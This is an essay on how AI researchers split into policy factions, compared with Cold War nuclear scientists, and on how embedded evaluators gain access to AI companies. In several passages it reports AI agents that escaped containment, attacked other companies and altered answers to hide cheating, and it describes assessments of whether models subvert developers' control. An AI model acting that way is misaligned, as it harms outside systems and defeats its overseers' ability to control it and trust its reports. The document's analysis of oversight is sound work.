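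In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement including authoritarian states.

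In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

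The speed limit alone would not gain the time that Amodei wants. Even if every wait delayed the next model by its full length, one year would take at least four generations of models:

365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4 generations

365 ÷ 60 ≈ 6 generations

365 ÷ 14 ≈ 26 generations

The first two figures are for the proposed law and the last is for Anthropic's own rule. The rest of the year or two would have to come from the fifth element, and direct limits on the pace of the most advanced models are much harder to agree on.

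Pacing is the AI position closest to finite containment. Its supporters accept a dangerous technology, want to limit it and work hard on verification. But the GAC wanted to rule out one kind of weapon, while the pacing researchers mostly want to limit how fast AI develops. A speed limit is easier for a company to accept because the company gives up nothing permanently. However, the dangerous system still arrives, so the policy succeeds only if researchers use the time well.

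Each company also has a reason to cheat, or at least to wait for the others. Axios makes this point in the title of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, publicly backed the September proposal within a day, as did the heads of OpenAI and xAI. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the companies police themselves, especially since Anthropic was winning. The November proposal partly answers this objection because it calls for a law, but Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it was received coldly outside Anthropic.

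### Stay ahead

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that became the best-known case for an American lead in AI. Aschenbrenner argues that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will improve it fastest, so even a small lead will grow and could become a military advantage large enough to disarm a rival. According to Amadori and colleagues, advocates of this view hope that a coalition of democracies will win and then use its position to press other countries into an agreement against proliferation.

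Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a safety problem without losing its lead, while a country one month ahead cannot. This is the best argument for the position, because it gives even people who fear superintelligence a reason to want a lead.

Amodei pressed the case most prominently in 2026. In May, Anthropic wrote that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" and warned the United States against making it easier for China to catch up. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed an alliance of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes these plans, which also included tighter controls on chip exports. In September, he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position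 on China", according to Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026).

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what "leading" means, since a country can be ahead in models and behind in factories, energy or engineers. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes so powerful that none of those matter. Wiesner similarly pointed out that each new weapon in the nuclear arms race left both the United States and the Soviet Union less secure.

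The lead-keepers resemble the military-superiority school in distrusting a closed rival, but they differ on how the race ends. Teller thought it could end only if Soviet society changed, while Aschenbrenner expected one side to win and then offer terms to everybody else. The United States was in roughly that position when it offered the Baruch Plan, and Stalin refused. A decisive lead in AI might be far more intimidating than a handful of bombs, but a rival who expected it would have strong reason to race harder, or to attack before the lead became decisive.

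The AI lead-keepers also disagree with Teller about secrecy, which he wanted to reduce. They want to restrict chips and stop foreign companies from copying American models. Teller's view now has more support among people who want to give the models away.

### Researchers who reject the question

All three answers assume that somebody may soon build a system powerful enough to decide the fate of countries. Many researchers either do not accept this or think other issues should come first. Gilpin's schools did not include people who doubted that the bomb mattered much, because Hiroshima had settled that question.

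Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change industry because factories had to reorganize around it. They argue that turning a better model into useful products and changing how people work both take much longer than inventing the model, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences, and that this leaves time to adapt.

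If they are right, a rival that builds a better model first gains something, but not the power to dictate terms. Narayanan and Kapoor also think governments cannot keep AI from spreading, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. In their view, trying to confine it to a few companies would create new dangers by concentrating power. They instead recommend resilience, which means strengthening defenses, such as computer security, that limit damage no matter who has the technology.

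Some events of the past year count against this view. By June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei, and the agents that attacked other companies in July could do so without society first reorganizing around them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that adoption should be fastest at software companies, and that the July attacks are a reason to improve computer security. Some academics also suspect the companies of exaggerating. When Anthropic warned in June that AI might soon improve itself, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big companies of joining a "hype train", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

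Researchers who put present harms first have a different objection. Whether or not they expect superintelligence, they think talk of it takes money and attention from people AI is already hurting. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reviews their reaction to two public letters of 2023, one calling for a pause and the other warning of extinction. Some accused the signers of trying to shut out competitors. Others pointed out that some signers ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. Nearly all complained that the letters neglected AI's current social effects. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, list several of these effects, including deepfakes, more precise and deadly warfare, and the exploitation of workers who label data in poor countries.

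Their best argument is that these harms are certain and that a government can act on them without anyone else's consent. If a biased system denies people jobs in Ohio, the remedy does not depend on what China builds. They can also argue that governments often use a foreign rival as an excuse for not regulating at home. But their approach offers little guidance if the danger from advanced systems is real, since national rules on hiring software would not limit it.

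The position has a partial precedent outside Gilpin's scheme. Barry Commoner and Linus Pauling campaigned against fallout, which was a present harm, and their work also served the cause of arms control. Researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with extinction could likewise cooperate on rules both want, such as outside audits. Roytburg and Miller urge this and report broad support for the 2023 pause in both communities, but *Measuring the Machine* describes outrage among ethics researchers. Both accounts are probably true of some ethics researchers.

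Advocates of open models want companies to publish their models so that anyone can run and modify them. LeCun, who defended openness before a Senate committee in 2023, argues that breakthroughs spread too quickly to give anyone a lasting advantage. He expects people to use AI assistants that block attacks by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. On this view, the danger is that one government or company will control the technology, and widespread access to good models protects people against a rival's model.

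But a published model cannot be recalled. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, defenders need a defense ready the day it is released. Teller's plan to publish weapons research had the same weakness. In the summer of 2026, supporters of open models published a letter that Anthropic did not sign. According to Willison, the company replied by warning about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Supporters of openness have also become more cautious. Participants in a workshop described in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) stressed that openness does not guarantee responsibility and discussed ways to withdraw models.

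### Whether people stay in one group

Amodei, Bengio and Russell all warned of serious risks from AI at a Senate hearing in July 2023. They had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They have since come to support different policies.

| Researcher | Position in 2023 | Position in 2025–26 | Moved? |
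|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Extinction warning and a six-month pause | Prohibition | Further in the same direction |
| Stuart Russell | Extinction warning and a six-month pause | Prohibition | Further in the same direction |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction warning | Prohibition | From a warning to a policy |
| Ilya Sutskever | Extinction warning | Pacing | From a warning to a policy |
| Dario Amodei | Extinction warning, but saw little sense in a pause | Pacing and a national lead | Partway |
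| Yann LeCun | Almost no risk; open models | Almost no risk; open models | No |

The table covers six famous people, who are the easiest to classify, as Bethe and Teller were. Still, the pattern resembles that of the atomic scientists, who began to disagree only after the 1946 plan failed. The 2023 extinction statement was a single sentence that asked for no particular policy, so people with incompatible plans could sign it. Many signers discovered how much they disagreed only when they had to propose policies.

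The five who signed it have all moved toward stricter, or at least more definite, measures. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI began to advance much faster in the summer of 2026 and OpenAI's agents attacked other companies. A good classification can explain this kind of move, since he gave his test for a useful pause and then said that current models had met it. Skeptics can point out that a company in the lead loses less from a slowdown than its competitors do. His argument depends on how fast AI is advancing, not on his motives, and the companies have the best information about that speed.

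### Whether one answer predicts the others

A researcher's estimate of the danger gives a rough idea of which policy they support. Amadori and colleagues list Hinton's estimate as 50 percent, Amodei's as 10 to 25 percent and LeCun's as zero. Hinton favors a ban, Amodei a slowdown and LeCun open models. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon were also more likely to think that someone could always turn it off.

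But there are large exceptions. Hubinger fears extinction within ten years and says his company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but he works there anyway. Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft an AI safety bill in California, gave an estimate of 80 percent in 2023, higher than Hinton's. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he and two co-authors nevertheless proposed a form of deterrence in which countries would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. He also wanted the United States to stay competitive. Researchers at four companies trying to build very advanced AI signed the statement asking governments to prohibit superintelligence.

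Views on openness are even harder to predict from views on danger. In its reply to the pacing statement, OpenAI named the open-source community as a partner, although open models would make any slowdown harder to enforce. People who want to stay ahead of China may oppose publishing models because Chinese companies could copy them, or favor it because developers around the world would otherwise build on Chinese ones. The physicists' disagreements over secrecy similarly did not match the divisions between their schools.

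Even within one faction, people disagree about a lot. The person who ran the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* said that the main impression was of "a wide range of views". An official who followed Gilpin's advice and invited one researcher from each faction would probably hear a real argument about how dangerous AI is, but might not hear one about what to do with China.

### Where Amodei belongs

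Amodei fits two factions because he wants to slow AI down and also wants the United States to stay ahead of China. In the November essay he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Bauschard thinks this contradicts Amodei's warnings that AI might escape human control.

The two aims are compatible only if China also slows down or cannot use an American slowdown to catch up. Otherwise, if the United States is nine months ahead and slows itself by a year, it ends up three months behind. Amodei proposes negotiations with China to meet the first condition and export controls to meet the second. These policies conflict, because a government trying to deny China chips has less to offer in a negotiation and gives China more reason to see a proposed slowdown as a way of preserving the American lead, much as Molotov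 said of the Baruch Plan.

Oppenheimer faced a similar problem in 1947, when his three kinds of security conflicted, but he did not think he had to give up any of them. By that precedent, Amodei belongs with the finite containment school, whose members also wanted both a strong position and a limit. But he is harder to place than Oppenheimer because he runs a company that builds and sells the technology he wants to slow down.

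## What gives AI researchers access and credibility

As head of Anthropic, Amodei helps decide which outsiders may study its unreleased models. The physicists who advised on nuclear weapons had no such power, because the government owned the secrets. Access to the most advanced AI now depends mainly on working for a private company rather than holding a security clearance. Officials still choose their advisers, but many of the people who know the technology best work for the companies or need their permission to see it.

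### Invitations from governments

In September 2026 the United Nations Security Council invited Bengio, who wants to prohibit superintelligence, to brief it on AI. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* describes AI agents that escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also spoke. In a letter to AI researchers that the newsletter Transformer published on October 8, Bengio (2026) called their speeches "very similar to mine". He also reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

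The control scientists had no such access after 1947. Today a demand for prohibition does not shut a researcher out, but Bengio is one of the most famous scientists in the field, and the Security Council might not have invited a little-known researcher with the same views. Altman and Amodei had their companies behind them.

Congress has also heard from several factions. Amodei, Bengio, Russell and LeCun all testified to Senate committees in 2023. But these are the famous cases, and only a count of witnesses by employer and position would show whether they are typical.

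Researchers inside the government depend on both the administration and AI companies. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about catastrophic risk, became head of AI safety at the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall would be the center's new director. Fall had managed research as head of the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The center can test unreleased models only if companies cooperate, because Congress has not required them to provide access.

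Fellowships also give researchers access to government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays technology specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico reported that much of the institute's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on extinction risk and is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics objected that one donor with strong views on AI was paying staff who would help write the rules for it.

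The objection has some force, because a small congressional office may have nobody else who understands the subject. But the office can ignore its fellow's advice. Politico documented the money and the placements, but not whether they changed what the offices did.

### METR at Anthropic

In his September 2026 essay on pacing AI, Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators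 have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because criminals could use some of the information and competitors could use more of it. Outsiders would therefore examine the evidence and tell the public their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

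Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark analysis, which readers could check, gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method. The redacted evidence must have helped METR choose a figure within that range. But METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst might have chosen a different figure.

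METR had less access for an earlier report but could show more of its evidence. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and, apart from exceptions noted in the report, redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This may be because the report was about the danger from misbehaving agents rather than a company's speed of research, which is the kind of thing competitors most want to know.

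Even so, METR's terms were better than those of most Cold War advisers. In 1970 John Foster summarized a secret panel's findings on missile defense for the Senate, and two of the panel's members had to correct him. METR writes its own conclusions and can tell readers when a conclusion rests on evidence that Anthropic withheld.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. All four assessments are pilots, each on a different subject.

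| Assessor | What it examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
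| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the assessors' time. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the management will see all the evidence.

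An unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing anything an OpenAI employee says unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system rarely works, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo has no data of its own, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip, but it makes the assessors much less useful to a worried employee.

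AI safety researchers quickly complained that the program fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible outsiders.

The complaints grew in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

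Apollo was able to make the dispute over scope public, whoever is right about it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. The scientists of Project Vista had no such right when the Air Force suppressed their report. Apollo also has an audience in Washington, since its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified to the Senate about misaligned AI.

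### Whether the evaluators are independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers flatly that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shared a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

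Gyges also thought METR had too few people. Bot Mutiny reports that the first assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks:

2.5 × 11 = 27.5 weeks of work

The work took about half a year of one person's time and examined a company whose own staff disagree about how to interpret the evidence. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

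Personal ties have not kept METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the company's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and expected the company to revise the report. But the review embarrassed Anthropic only a little, and nobody knows what would happen if METR concluded that the company should stop training a valuable model.

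Goodfire probably has the weakest claim to independence. Mowshowitz thought its assignment looked a lot like contract work, because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to give an impartial assessment of a company that might buy it.

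All these organizations want to be invited back, which gives the companies influence over them. The sponsors of the Cold War summer studies had the same influence over their advisers. Neither publication rights nor unpaid work removes it. A law giving evaluators a right of entry would remove it, provided that the companies did not also choose the evaluators.

### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on September 7, 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his statement that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

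Two senior researchers who remained at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, and Samuel Marks, speaking only for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

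In a letter on October 8, Bengio asked others to follow. He admitted that he had once fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning", telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody else would find a fix in time. He thought company researchers were now in a similar position. In his view, their safety work was not slowing the race enough, and it sometimes conflicted with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not accept that a company had to keep going because a rival might be worse. He was also recruiting, and told readers that LawZero and groups like it lacked time "and people like you".

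The best argument for staying is that a worried researcher's resignation doesn't take the company out of the race, and somebody less worried may take the job. Bengio himself granted that people inside have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. They can also be more believable, as when Marks admits that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", which his employer would find it easier to deny.

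Employees who stay also have some evidence that they can change what their companies do. More than 1,300 of them signed the July letter on pacing AI, and Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response. The companies paused while they investigated their models' attacks on outside systems, so the attacks may have mattered more than the letter. The effect was also limited, since OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28.

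Coxon gave the best reply to this argument when he explained why his colleagues stayed. Bengio quotes him as saying that they had "accepted that the whole race is happening" and tried only to make their own part of it safe. Primack and von Hippel had noticed something similar in government advisers, who kept putting off using their influence and never used it. Researchers who stay for influence should therefore be able to name a decision they changed, or at least one that would make them leave.

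Employees' financial stakes make their choice harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and employees with shares would gain a great deal if the company did well. This does not make their argument wrong, but it gives others reason to ask for evidence.

Some researchers have left AI companies without losing all their access. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* the decision to move to METR, which was by then working inside Anthropic. Benton thought competition pushed every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. People like Benton are valuable to an evaluator because they know where to look, but they would also be examining former colleagues, which is what worried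 Gyges.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture" strategy based on fear-mongering. In this kind of capture, established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. Axios reported in December that he had used the phrase again to describe Amodei's November 2026 plan to regulate the most advanced models.

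Amodei answered the first accusation within days, pointing out that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of startups and had no reason to harm them. The company had also supported a California AI safety law that exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements, an exemption it would not have wanted if it were trying to crush small competitors.

The reply works well against the charge that safety rules hurt startups, but less well against the charge that they hurt rivals nearly as big as Anthropic. A rule that applies only to the most advanced models leaves a small company alone until it catches up, then imposes audits, evaluators and waiting periods just as it becomes a serious competitor. Anthropic already has the resources for all of these. But a mandatory wait hurts the leader most, because it has the most to gain from using its new model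 to build the next one.

Sacks's charge also doesn't explain why so many people without a stake in Anthropic want stricter rules than it does. Bengio would prohibit what Amodei wants to pace, and Coxon gave up his job. If fear of AI were only a business strategy, it should be strongest among people who profit from it. A company can still exploit a fear that others sincerely hold, so officials have to judge each proposed rule by whom it would burden. Sacks made his career investing in technology companies, so he is not a neutral judge of that either.

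### What Wilson's history suggests about AI experts

In August 2026 the social scientist Nathan Matias read Wilson's history of the arms controllers as a warning about his own field. He made a "bingo card" of things in the book that he recognized from debates about AI. One was the argument that only more research on a dangerous technology can protect society from it. Another was the scientist who hides investments and consulting work while seeking influence in government.

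He drew the lesson that people should watch words such as "safety" and "alignment", because whoever defines them can steer policy, as the arms controllers did with "stability". They should also ask how a truth-teller with inside knowledge gained access, and who benefits from what that person says. He also cited a naval officer's observation that physicists had so much influence because nuclear weapons were rarely used, which left officials dependent on experts' forecasts. Forecasts about superintelligence have the same advantage because it does not exist yet.

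Matias applied the test to himself. He wants governments, universities and auditing firms to pay people a steady middle-class salary to check AI systems, and he acknowledged that this was a financial argument too. His honesty is welcome, but it shows that the test cannot help an official decide which expert is right if every expert in the debate has something to gain.

The comparison with Wilson's physicists is also weaker than it looks, because Wilson had to search archives to find their contracts, while Amodei's role running Anthropic is public knowledge. Hidden interests are more likely among professors with consulting work, researchers who left a company but kept their shares, and groups that depend on a few donors. Readers of the 1968 missile defense article would have learned something from a list of its authors' clients, and readers of an open letter about AI would learn something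 from a list of its signers' financial ties.

Wilson was more careful about the present. He told the Harvard Gazette he had "a hunch" that Silicon Valley now supplied some of the most influential research elites, alongside the missile companies. But the arrangements he found had been secret at the time, so he thought it might take a future historian to understand the current ones. He asked scientists to be clear about what they value and what larger forces they serve, but otherwise declined to tell them how to behave.

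### Whom legislators and the public believe

A few studies have measured trust directly. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whom they trusted to develop AI. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and nearly as many trusted the military. Somewhat fewer trusted technology companies, and Facebook was trusted least. The survey came four years before ChatGPT, when most people had little reason to think about AI.

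In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 percent of American adults and 55 percent of AI experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Distrust of the companies is therefore common even among people who know the technology well. Sixty-two percent of the public also doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively.

Evidence about legislators is scarcer. In an experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Some emails offered expert information, some told a story, and others only introduced the think tank. Legislators responded about equally to the stories and the expert information, and more to either than to the introduction alone. If the same holds in Congress, a researcher who can describe an AI agent breaking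 into a company may get further than one who offers a careful estimate.

None of these studies compared researchers with different policies or employers. A legislator may distrust Anthropic but believe an Anthropic scientist who says its models are dangerous, or may believe the same scientist more after the scientist resigns. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people the same warning attributed variously to a professor, a company employee and someone who had just quit. For now, claims about which AI faction officials find most credible rest on anecdotes such as Bengio's invitation to the Security Council.
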